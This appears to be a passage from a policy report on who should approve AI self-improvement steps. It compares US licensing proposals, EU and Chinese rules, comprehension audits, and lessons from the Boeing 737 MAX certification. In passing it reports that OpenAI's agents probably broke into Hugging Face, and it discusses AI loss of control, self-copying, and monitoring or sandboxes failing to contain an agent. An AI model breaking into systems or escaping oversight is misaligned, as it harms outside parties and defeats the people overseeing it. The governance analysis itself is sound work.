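Self-policing is weak because one company's caution does not bind another. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but Google, which also signed the accord, then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing "all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". If he was right, Google was seeing the same trend that Anthropic gave as a reason to slow down.

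This doesn't prove that Google was reckless. Its models may have been safer than the one OpenAI shelved, and a release is not in itself a self-improvement step. Anthropic announced its training delay only on 30 November, so Google had not yet had a chance to match it. But if Google decides not to match it, the accord doesn't require it to explain why.

The companies could try to solve this among themselves, since the accord commits them to meet regularly and agree on standards. That may work for testing methods, but an agreement to slow down would be riskier for them, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. A regulator could impose the same delay on all of them without that antitrust risk.

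A regulator could also assess the laboratories together, as Burtsev's model suggests an approver should. The companies could do this themselves only by sharing their most valuable secrets with each other.

There is a good case for an approver with authority over the companies, but there are also good objections to making that approver a national licensing regulator.

### Expertise

The science of assessing these risks is immature, and the people who understand it best mostly work for the developers. Lifland, who supports a government power to block models, accepts that officials would have to make contested judgment calls. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions, but officials following one would still lack evidence that has not yet been produced.

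Funding evaluators would be easier for the federal government than recruiting and keeping them. Placing six embedded evaluators, as at Anthropic, with each of the five developers that signed the accord would take 30 people. At $400,000 each, a figure invented for illustration, they would cost $12 million a year, which is more than CAISSI's whole budget but a tiny amount for the federal government. The government might struggle to recruit them because AI companies pay so much more, and it might not be able to keep them if the political leadership changed every few months.

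Licensed private evaluators would partly solve this, because METR and similar groups already have the staff. The agency would then need only enough experts to tell good evaluations from bad ones, fewer than it would need to do the evaluations itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that testing and auditing would have real force under this plan and asks Anthropic to explain how they could.

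Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research than have officials judge whether each model's safeguards are good enough. A limit on computing power would be cruder, but inspectors could check it without first working out what a model might do. But a company could keep improving its models within the limit through better algorithms.

### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for frontier laboratories would favor companies that can afford large legal teams, because those companies would end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who have the power to switch it off.

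Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes the accusation more personal. It argues that Anthropic and the AI safety movement, from which many of the outside evaluators come, are so close that regulation would amount to Anthropic's associates supervising its competitors. Much of the article is insinuation, but its claim about sample legislation from Anthropic is easy to check. It reports that the legislation would define a frontier model as one trained with 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, while California and New York use 10<sup>26</sup> and the best current models take about 10<sup>27</sup>. If so, the rule would cover models trained with a hundredth as much computation as the leading ones, even though Amodei says he wants to regulate only frontier companies.

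Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, makes the opposite complaint. According to Diario TI, he argues that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes in his essays. Both complaints could be right, because a light rule that covers many companies would suit a large developer.

The obvious reply is that a company approving its own steps is already completely captured. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and for that reason doesn't think the head of the company winning the race should set the pace.

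This reply doesn't settle the matter, because a captured regulator could be worse than having none if its approval protected a company in court or reassured the public about a step that nobody had properly examined. Amodei's proposal deals with the first danger by keeping companies liable for harm even when they have complied with the regulations. For the second, Congress could set the threshold high enough to exempt small developers, require the agency to publish its reasons, and ban officials from joining a developer soon after leaving. None of these measures would prevent capture entirely.

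### Rivals abroad

A licensing regulator would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Hot Air points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index of AI ability. By that measure, American companies could not slow down much for the sake of caution without losing their lead. Amodei estimates a larger lead, but says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

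Lifland has estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improved model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty. If the United States had a 12-month lead, it would still be ahead after either delay. If it had a six-month lead, the second delay would use up most of it, and an extension by the agency would use up the rest.

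Amodei replies that the government can slow China down at the same time. He supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and wants better protection against theft of American models. He would also crack down on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Slower progress in America might also slow rivals that copy American work, but if Chinese developers are as close as the Kimi score suggests, they may soon no longer need to copy.

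Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China. On this view, a national regulator is useful because it can stop American companies from advancing faster than their safeguards, but it is too narrow because it cannot restrain China.

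### State control of the most capable systems

A government that decides which AI systems may exist, and who may use them, could use that power for its own ends. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute made this objection even to the voluntary June order. He worried that the NSA's director would have so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with. He gave the example of Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

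A licensing requirement would give officials much more power over companies. They could delay one company's model while approving a rival's, or demand favours unrelated to safety in return for approval. The danger is greatest for self-improvement, because the models concerned may be in use only inside the company, so the public could not compare the official reasons for refusal with the model itself. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, one secretary would define what needs a permit and decide who gets it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists nationalization as an option. These powers should worry both conservative critics of Amodei and progressive critics of Trump, since neither group can be sure who will appoint the secretary.

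Governments can already pressure companies informally through contracts, investigations and public attacks. A licensing law would at least require an agency to make a formal decision that a company could challenge. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American courts can set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. Congress could also give the decision to a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms, although recent presidents have claimed wide powers to remove such officials.

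Judicial review would work better against unfair refusals than against careless approvals. A developer that lost months of work would have strong reason to sue and could afford to. Members of the public would often struggle to show a court that an approval had harmed them, and might not know that the agency had approved a step inside a company. Evidence would also be a problem, because the tests under the June order are classified and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. A licensing law could address some of this by giving someone with access to the evidence, such as an inspector general, the power to challenge an approval on the public's behalf. None of the American proposals described here appears to do this.

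## The European Union and China: what their regulators may approve or stop

The European Union can order an AI developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine the developer for refusing, a kind of authority that Congress has only debated. Chinese officials go further and decide whether a generative AI service may open to the public. But both powers mainly cover products, and a company can spend months improving its AI without offering a product.

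### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' software. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

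Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn of a large model before training ends. Articles 53 and 55 require the developer to document the model, test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer never has to wait for the Commission's consent.

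National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* summary.

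Article 93 contains the European Commission's strongest power. According to the current text on the Commission's *Article 93* page, it may "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may request that a developer reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern".

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores its requests. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

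This is a veto, like most of the powers in Amodei's outline. If a developer in talks with the Commission offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may also make that offer binding. It could do this with Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, if Anthropic offered it.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

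According to Gilbert + Tobin, that chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of human control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories also have to tell the AI Office how they have used a model to develop other models, and how they plan to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. If they answered honestly, the AI Office would know more about self-improvement than any American official is entitled to know.

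The company still makes the decision. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable under criteria they wrote themselves. They must describe whether governments influence that decision, so a company could comply by reporting that none do.

The timing also rules out approval. The AI Office receives the full report on a model by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer has sent a shorter interim report and the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith.

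The Code does ask for some separation of roles inside the company. One way to meet its rules on responsibility is to have an executive who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research or product development. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic appointed Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is also its chief scientist. Anthropic could give the monitoring job to somebody else under the Code, but Kaplan's two roles show how easily the same person can be responsible for both developing models and judging their risks.

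Incident reports are due sooner. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. If the duty covers models still in testing, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to tell the AI Office.

### Models that stay inside the company

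Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The rule comes from product safety law, where it makes sense because a prototype toy can hurt few people before it is sold. But an AI model may do its riskiest work before anyone outside the company can buy it.

A self-improvement step involves two models, the one being built and the one helping to build it. The research exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act clearly covers the first. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers the second, which is unreleased but already in use.

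Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act probably applies to a model that does research inside the company that developed it. The argument starts from the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A model that does research needs tools, computing power and access to code, so the developer has to build it into a larger AI system. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once it is built into one of the developer's own systems and that system is put into service.

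The same recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The recital and Article 3(63) also exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before release, which complicates Pistillo's argument. A developer would say that its unreleased model fits this exclusion exactly. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* takes that view and concludes that models used only for internal AI research fall outside the Code. Pistillo answers that the exclusion ends once the developer uses the model inside a system. Recital 25 supports his reading, because it keeps the Act in force for most AI systems used to conduct research.

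Article 2(6) separately exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, but the Act does not define that term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which counts small, controlled laboratory work as scientific but excludes product development. By that test, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but a model that improves a company's next product would not. He admits that size is a doubtful guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific.

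Pistillo has the better argument about the Act's purpose, since it would be odd to regulate a weak internal system and ignore the most capable one. But he calls the question open, and the Commission has not settled it. Its 2025 guidelines give no significant explanation of what developers must do during the development phase, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

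### A company in California

The Commission could not forbid a California company from letting an unreleased model work on its successor if the company kept the model, the people using it and its output outside the EU. Even on Pistillo's broad reading, the Act requires some connection to the EU, and here there would be none, however dangerous the work was.

European staff could create the connection, for example if engineers in a Paris office used the unreleased model to write training code. If a court agreed with Pistillo, the Commission could evaluate the model and, if it found a serious concern, request measures to reduce the risk. It might argue that these include not using the model in research on its successor. The company could probably avoid these powers by ending the Paris office's access to the model and continuing the work in California.

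Sharing the model's output with European staff would be a weaker basis for applying the Act. Article 2(1)(c) covers AI systems abroad whose output people use in the Union, but it does not mention general-purpose models. The Act's main duties for systems apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, and AI research is not on the list.

The Commission could also base its case on the company's European sales. According to its *General FAQ*, the rules can apply to a model used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. If the unreleased model does most of the development work on a product that Europeans will buy, it is arguably essential to providing that product. The company would reply that the product does not exist yet and that Article 2(8) protects the work of developing it. This reply is strong, and the Court of Justice of the EU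 would have to decide.

The Commission can be confident only of its power to restrict the successor's sale in Europe once it exists. That threat may influence a company with many European customers, but it would not protect against a loss of control during the research.

### Filing a service in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. Seven agencies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online content. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice includes most chatbots.

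Filing works as approval, despite its name. Provincial officials examine the application and test the service, then the CAC reviews it, and the company normally launches only after the CAC accepts the filing. The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

The assessment is mostly about content. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, from subverting state power to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The company, or a tester it hires, must show that at least 90% of a large sample of answers are acceptable. The standard also advises caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it includes no test for these abilities.

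The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer, like a Californian one, can therefore use an unreleased model to help develop the next one without filing anything. The Measures do require developers to train on lawfully obtained data.

China's ethics review comes closer to approving research itself. Under rules in force since December 2023, companies whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions must set up a review committee of at least seven people, including some from outside, which can reject a project. Government authorities must also organise a second review by independent experts for a short list of activities, which includes developing models that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety or health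 risks.

A reviewer worried about self-improvement could argue that an AI research agent belongs in the second group. The company might disagree, and the rule seems to have been written for other systems, such as medical or industrial ones. In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of separate ethics rules for AI.

The highest-ranking Chinese rule to change in 2026 was the Cybersecurity Law. Its amendments, in force since 1 January, include an article that commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules and monitor risks. The amendments do not require developers to get anyone's consent for a training run.

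The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published under the CAC's direction in September 2025, focuses more on control. It warns that AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for power, and it lists preventing loss of control among its principles. It recommends that people make the final decision at critical points and be able to stop a system in an emergency. These measures would help with an AI that had stopped following its instructions, but the Framework gives no procedure for a company that wants its AI to design the next model. It is also guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

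Chinese officials could probably stop more than these written rules provide for. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. If the leadership wanted a training run to end, the developer would probably comply without asking for the legal basis.

### Six questions, two regulators

| Question | European Union | China |
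|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commission, through its AI Office | The CAC, after provincial officials; ethics committees for some research |
| Can they refuse or stop a step? | They can restrict or withdraw a model, but approval is not required first | They can refuse or suspend a public service, and reject some research |
| What do they lose by refusing? | European access to a model, and perhaps good relations with Washington | Growth, and ground in the competition with the United States |
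| What evidence do they see? | The developer's reports, plus any evaluation the Commission orders | Content tests by the developer and officials |
| Whom does the decision bind? | Developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based | Services for the public in mainland China |
| Who can review it? | The Court of Justice of the EU | Chinese courts, which are not independent of the Communist Party |

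The EU is relevant to designing an international approver because its 27 member states have already given one body, the European Commission, the power to act against a model. France is home to Mistral, which develops general-purpose models, but cannot exempt it from a Commission decision. Member states advise the Commission through a joint board, and none has a veto. However, these states already shared a court, a parliament and decades of common product law, and the United States and China share none of these.

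For models made in California, the EU also resembles the "rest of the world" in the first section's invented example, so it could be more willing than Washington to refuse. But the same Act also requires the Commission to support innovation, and Europeans who lost a useful model would complain to it.

The conflict of interest is more obvious in China, where the government that accepts filings also wants AI to be widely used. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% adoption by 2027. An official who delayed a leading model for safety reasons would be working against that plan.

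Yet a government that promotes an industry can still be strict with it. Chinese officials have delayed chatbots and forced companies to filter answers, even though this hurt the companies, because the leadership fears political instability. Whether they would be as strict about self-improvement depends on whether the leadership fears losing control of AI as much. The CAC's long experience of testing chatbot answers would be of little use in regulating self-improvement.

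### Auditing what the researchers understand

Under both EU and Chinese rules, a model gets the most scrutiny when it is released to the public. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue that such rules miss the risks of automated AI research, and point out that some of the year's worst incidents involved unreleased models.

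They argue that a person must understand AI-written work to give the "explicit human approval" in the Beijing rule, because approving it "without comprehension is meaningless". The risk is already practical. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

One proposal is a comprehension audit, similar to a doctoral oral exam. Auditors with access to the developer's internal work choose a contribution, such as a change to the training method or a finished experiment, and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people get a short time to prepare, then explain the work in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes without using AI to produce answers.

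Together, they must thoroughly understand the design, the software and the process, and know the main results well. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the field knows.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the developer must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and could have to reverse earlier releases. The team can appeal to a review board, and managers may not punish individuals for a poor result.

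The auditors would check only a sample. If a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail, and the auditors want a probability *p* of finding at least one failure, they need to audit at least

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

contributions, chosen at random. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90.

Random audits can detect a general decline in understanding, but they are poor at finding one dangerous change. If a developer made 200 contributions in a quarter and one was dangerous, 17 random audits would have only an 8.5% chance of including it. Auditors would improve those odds by also choosing work that looked important or badly reviewed, as the paper recommends. Most contributions would still go ahead without an audit, so the scheme adds a power to stop work without requiring approval of each step.

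Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that reviewers' attention was declining in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or programmers may be submitting more routine code, which needs fewer comments. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, as before. Open-source projects may also differ a lot from projects inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

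No frontier developer has tried the audits, and the proposed pilot would not require the developer to stop anything. According to the paper, auditors would be more independent if the law required the audits and did not let the company choose them. Without that legal requirement, the company's own research leaders would enforce the pauses, so the company would still make the final decision.

The Commission could be the review board or appoint the auditors, but it would probably need a new law. Article 92 gives its experts access to models and source code, but does not clearly let them require researchers to take an exam.

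## The Boeing 737 MAX: when foreign regulators stopped relying on the home regulator

Neither the European Commission nor China's CAC can inspect research that stays inside a Californian company. Unless an international body gains that power, other governments will have to rely on what American officials find. Aviation regulators have worked this way for decades through mutual recognition, in which one state's regulator accepts another's findings without repeating the work.

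The system has a very good safety record, but it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. One of these airliners crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Regulators around the world had accepted the American approval of the aircraft, and after the second crash dozens of them grounded it before the American regulator did.

### How an approval travels

The manufacturer's home state certifies an airliner's design. The state where an airline registers an aircraft then certifies that the aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly.

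Under Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, states must recognise each other's certificates for individual aircraft if the requirements for issuing them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that China has put the same condition into its own aviation law.

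Under bilateral agreements, the importing state's regulator accepts most of the home regulator's work on a design. It still issues its own approval, but it concentrates on new features and on points where its rules differ. In March 2017 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the 737 MAX 19 days after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did. EASA could hardly have approved the aircraft so soon if it had repeated the FAA's work.

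Relying on the home regulator saves a great deal of duplicated testing, and small states could not do the testing anyway. But a mistake by the home regulator spreads to every state that accepts its findings. Each state is still sovereign over its own airspace, so a regulator that loses confidence in an aircraft can keep it out.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA, which Amodei offers as a model for AI regulation in Anthropic's June framework, delegates some of its certification work. American law lets it delegate to qualified private people, including a manufacturer's employees. Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people who checked its designs against federal rules on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

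After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel of experts to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The panel came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China and the European Union. It published its findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. These engineers had to judge whatever the FAA had not delegated, supervise Boeing's unit and cover all of Boeing's other airliners, with about two technical staff for each airliner. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the plans for certifying the 737 MAX, and delegated more as the project went on.

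Most aviation authorities delegate. The panel thought a regulator has to understand the aircraft well enough to know which decisions to make itself, but it did not consider heavy delegation inherently dangerous.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

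Boeing first designed the MCAS software for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let each activation move the stabiliser about four times as far. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on only one of them.

Boeing did not update its certification plans or some of its safety documents to describe the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing's submissions to the FAA lacked key details, such as where MCAS got its data and how far it could move the stabiliser. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of it.

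The FAA originally planned to approve the safety documents for MCAS itself. It later delegated that approval to Boeing's unit, so Boeing employees approved the company's safety assessment on the government's behalf. The panel believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

One calculation in that assessment shows what an independent reader might have questioned. Boeing had classed a certain MCAS failure as "hazardous", so the probability had to be no more than about one in 10 million per flight hour. Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by the chance that the aircraft would be flying in a particular range of speeds and manoeuvres, which it put at one in 1,000:

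$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

With the extra factor of one in 1,000, the system could fail once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times more often than without it, and still meet the requirement. The panel objected that this figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and was never meant for this purpose.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. The panel cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to react to abnormal events than official guidance assumed, even when they expected the events. One of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

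### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log.

The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

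On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. In December its analysts estimated that, without a software fix, the worldwide fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and so did every foreign regulator, although they did not have this estimate.

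On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people. Indonesia and Ethiopia had no part in designing or certifying the aircraft, but one crash happened in Ethiopia and the other just off Indonesia's coast.

### Delegation and conflict of interest

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The FAA had already found evidence of this pressure in its own interviews. Employees with doubts were expected to try to settle them inside Boeing's unit before taking them to the FAA's experts. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the panel's main findings were that Boeing withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

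In September 2020 a second investigation reached harsher conclusions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributes to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is a more partisan source than the international panel's findings, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews.

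JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the main factors, meaning that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA did not pass on what they knew. In 2013, for example, Boeing staff worried that regulators would ask for more certification work and pilot training if they saw MCAS as a new function, so the staff decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An employee who represented the FAA agreed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

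An AI regulator would be tempted to make the same arrangement, because most of the experts work for the developers. Boeing's representatives had the government's authority but were not independent of Boeing. The METR evaluators inside Anthropic receive no salary from the company, but they cannot stop anything.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that they had followed the certification rules. The committee's staff accepted that this might be true but thought it made matters worse, because an aircraft could then comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months. The international panel wrote, more cautiously, that as automated systems become more complex, regulations are less likely to cover every scenario, and complying with all of them "does not necessarily ensure safety".

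### Who grounded the aircraft, and when

China's aviation regulator acted first. On 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, it ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX. The order was expensive for the airlines, which had about a quarter of the 737 MAXs in service. The regulator's reason was that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after takeoff within five months.

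The FAA told foreign regulators the same day that it still considered the aircraft safe to fly. On 12 March, as EASA and others grounded it, the FAA's acting head said his agency had found no basis for grounding the aircraft and that no other authority had supplied data that would justify it. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to assure him that the aircraft was safe. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that linked the two accidents.

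| Authority | Grounded the 737 MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021, with passenger flights from January 2023 |
| Indonesia | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

The FAA had some reason to demand data, since a regulator that grounds aircraft on suspicion will sometimes ground safe ones. But Boeing and the FAA held the most important data, so the FAA was asking foreign regulators for evidence that the FAA itself was better placed to find.

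After March 2019, EASA stopped relying on the FAA's judgment of the 737 MAX. It insisted on approving Boeing's design changes without delegating any of the work to the FAA, and on reviewing the flight controls more widely. It also flew its own tests. China's regulator set its own conditions on the design changes, pilot training and the accident findings.

The reviews mostly supported the same repair. The first two safety issues in FAA (2021) are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once per event. EASA accepted this repair with a few differences, such as letting pilots silence a false stall warning that had distracted the crews and restricting some high-precision approaches. It cleared the aircraft 10 weeks after the FAA did, so a second review by a competent regulator need not add a long delay if the two work in parallel.

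China took far longer to let the MAX fly again, and it is hard to know why. Its regulator may have been more cautious, but China was also in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. Europe is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. The regulators best able to check an American aircraft therefore come from places with a commercial interest in delaying it. Their objections can still be right, and China was right to ground the MAX on 11 March. But a refusal from one of them is weaker evidence of danger than a refusal from a disinterested regulator would be.

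AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the panel's findings a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy" among the world's regulators. The same authorities nevertheless continued to accept the FAA's work on other aircraft under mutual recognition, though they examined new designs more closely.

### The reform of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the delegates. The FAA must now approve each person who joins a manufacturer's unit and assign its own advisers to them. It may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command,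 and they may not interfere with employees who act for the FAA.

The reform has not removed the conflict of interest. In 2024, an expert panel required by the same law reported that Boeing's structure still made retaliation against these employees possible. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, but in September 2025 it allowed the company to issue some of them again.

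The useful lesson for AI is probably the rule about assumptions. A regulator that cannot repeat a developer's work could still insist on judging for itself whether the most important assumptions are sound. For a self-improvement step, these might include the assumption that the developer's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, or that its sandbox would contain one.

### Certifying states instead of companies

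Trager and colleagues propose an international system for AI that borrows from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering rules. Under their approach, called jurisdictional certification, an International AI Organization would certify each state's regulation rather than individual companies or models.

The system would work in four steps:

1. The organization would set minimum standards together with national regulators, companies and outside experts.
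2. Each state would write the standards into its own law and enforce them. In one version, anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations would need a licence, and so would AI companies and data centres above a certain size. A developer would have to describe a model and its planned training to the national regulator before building it.
3. The organization would check whether the state had adopted the rules and could enforce them, and would then certify the state or refuse.
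4. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those states.

One proposal is to make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, a government has to be willing to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and each government hopes that another will do it. With this condition, enforcement would happen by default, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid it. The proponents acknowledge that the arrangement could fall apart if a few large markets left.

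Under this plan, the licensing regulator in the host state would approve a self-improvement step. The international organization would approve the regulator's system without seeing the step. One reason given for this arrangement is that it protects secrets, because national officials would act as a "firewall" between the developers and an international staff who might pass technical knowledge to rivals.

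### What the 737 MAX supports, and what it counts against

The case supports the idea that market access gives foreign regulators leverage. Boeing wanted to sell aircraft in Europe and China, so regulators there could demand changes and extra reviews even though they had no authority over its factory near Seattle. The FAA also needed other regulators' trust, which is probably why it let a panel that included Chinese officials study its certification work. The panel spent two weeks reading documents that Boeing held. Foreign officials can therefore get access to a company's files for a particular review, but this happened only after 346 people had died, and AI developers may guard their training methods more closely than Boeing guarded its certification files.

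It also supports the part of the proposal meant for smaller states. Indonesia and Ethiopia could not have repeated the FAA's work. Trager and colleagues would let the organization monitor companies at a state's request, which would pool expertise that these states cannot afford separately. But a state could request monitoring only of companies in its own jurisdiction. The organization would need a broader mandate to help Indonesia with an American product.

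The case is mainly evidence against treating a state's certificate as proof that any particular finding by its regulator is correct. The United States had laws, engineers, inspectors and one of the best safety records in the world, so an international body auditing its aviation system before the crashes would have certified it. The failure was in a few documents about one piece of software. An audit of the whole system would probably have missed them, just as a small random sample of audits would probably miss a single dangerous change.

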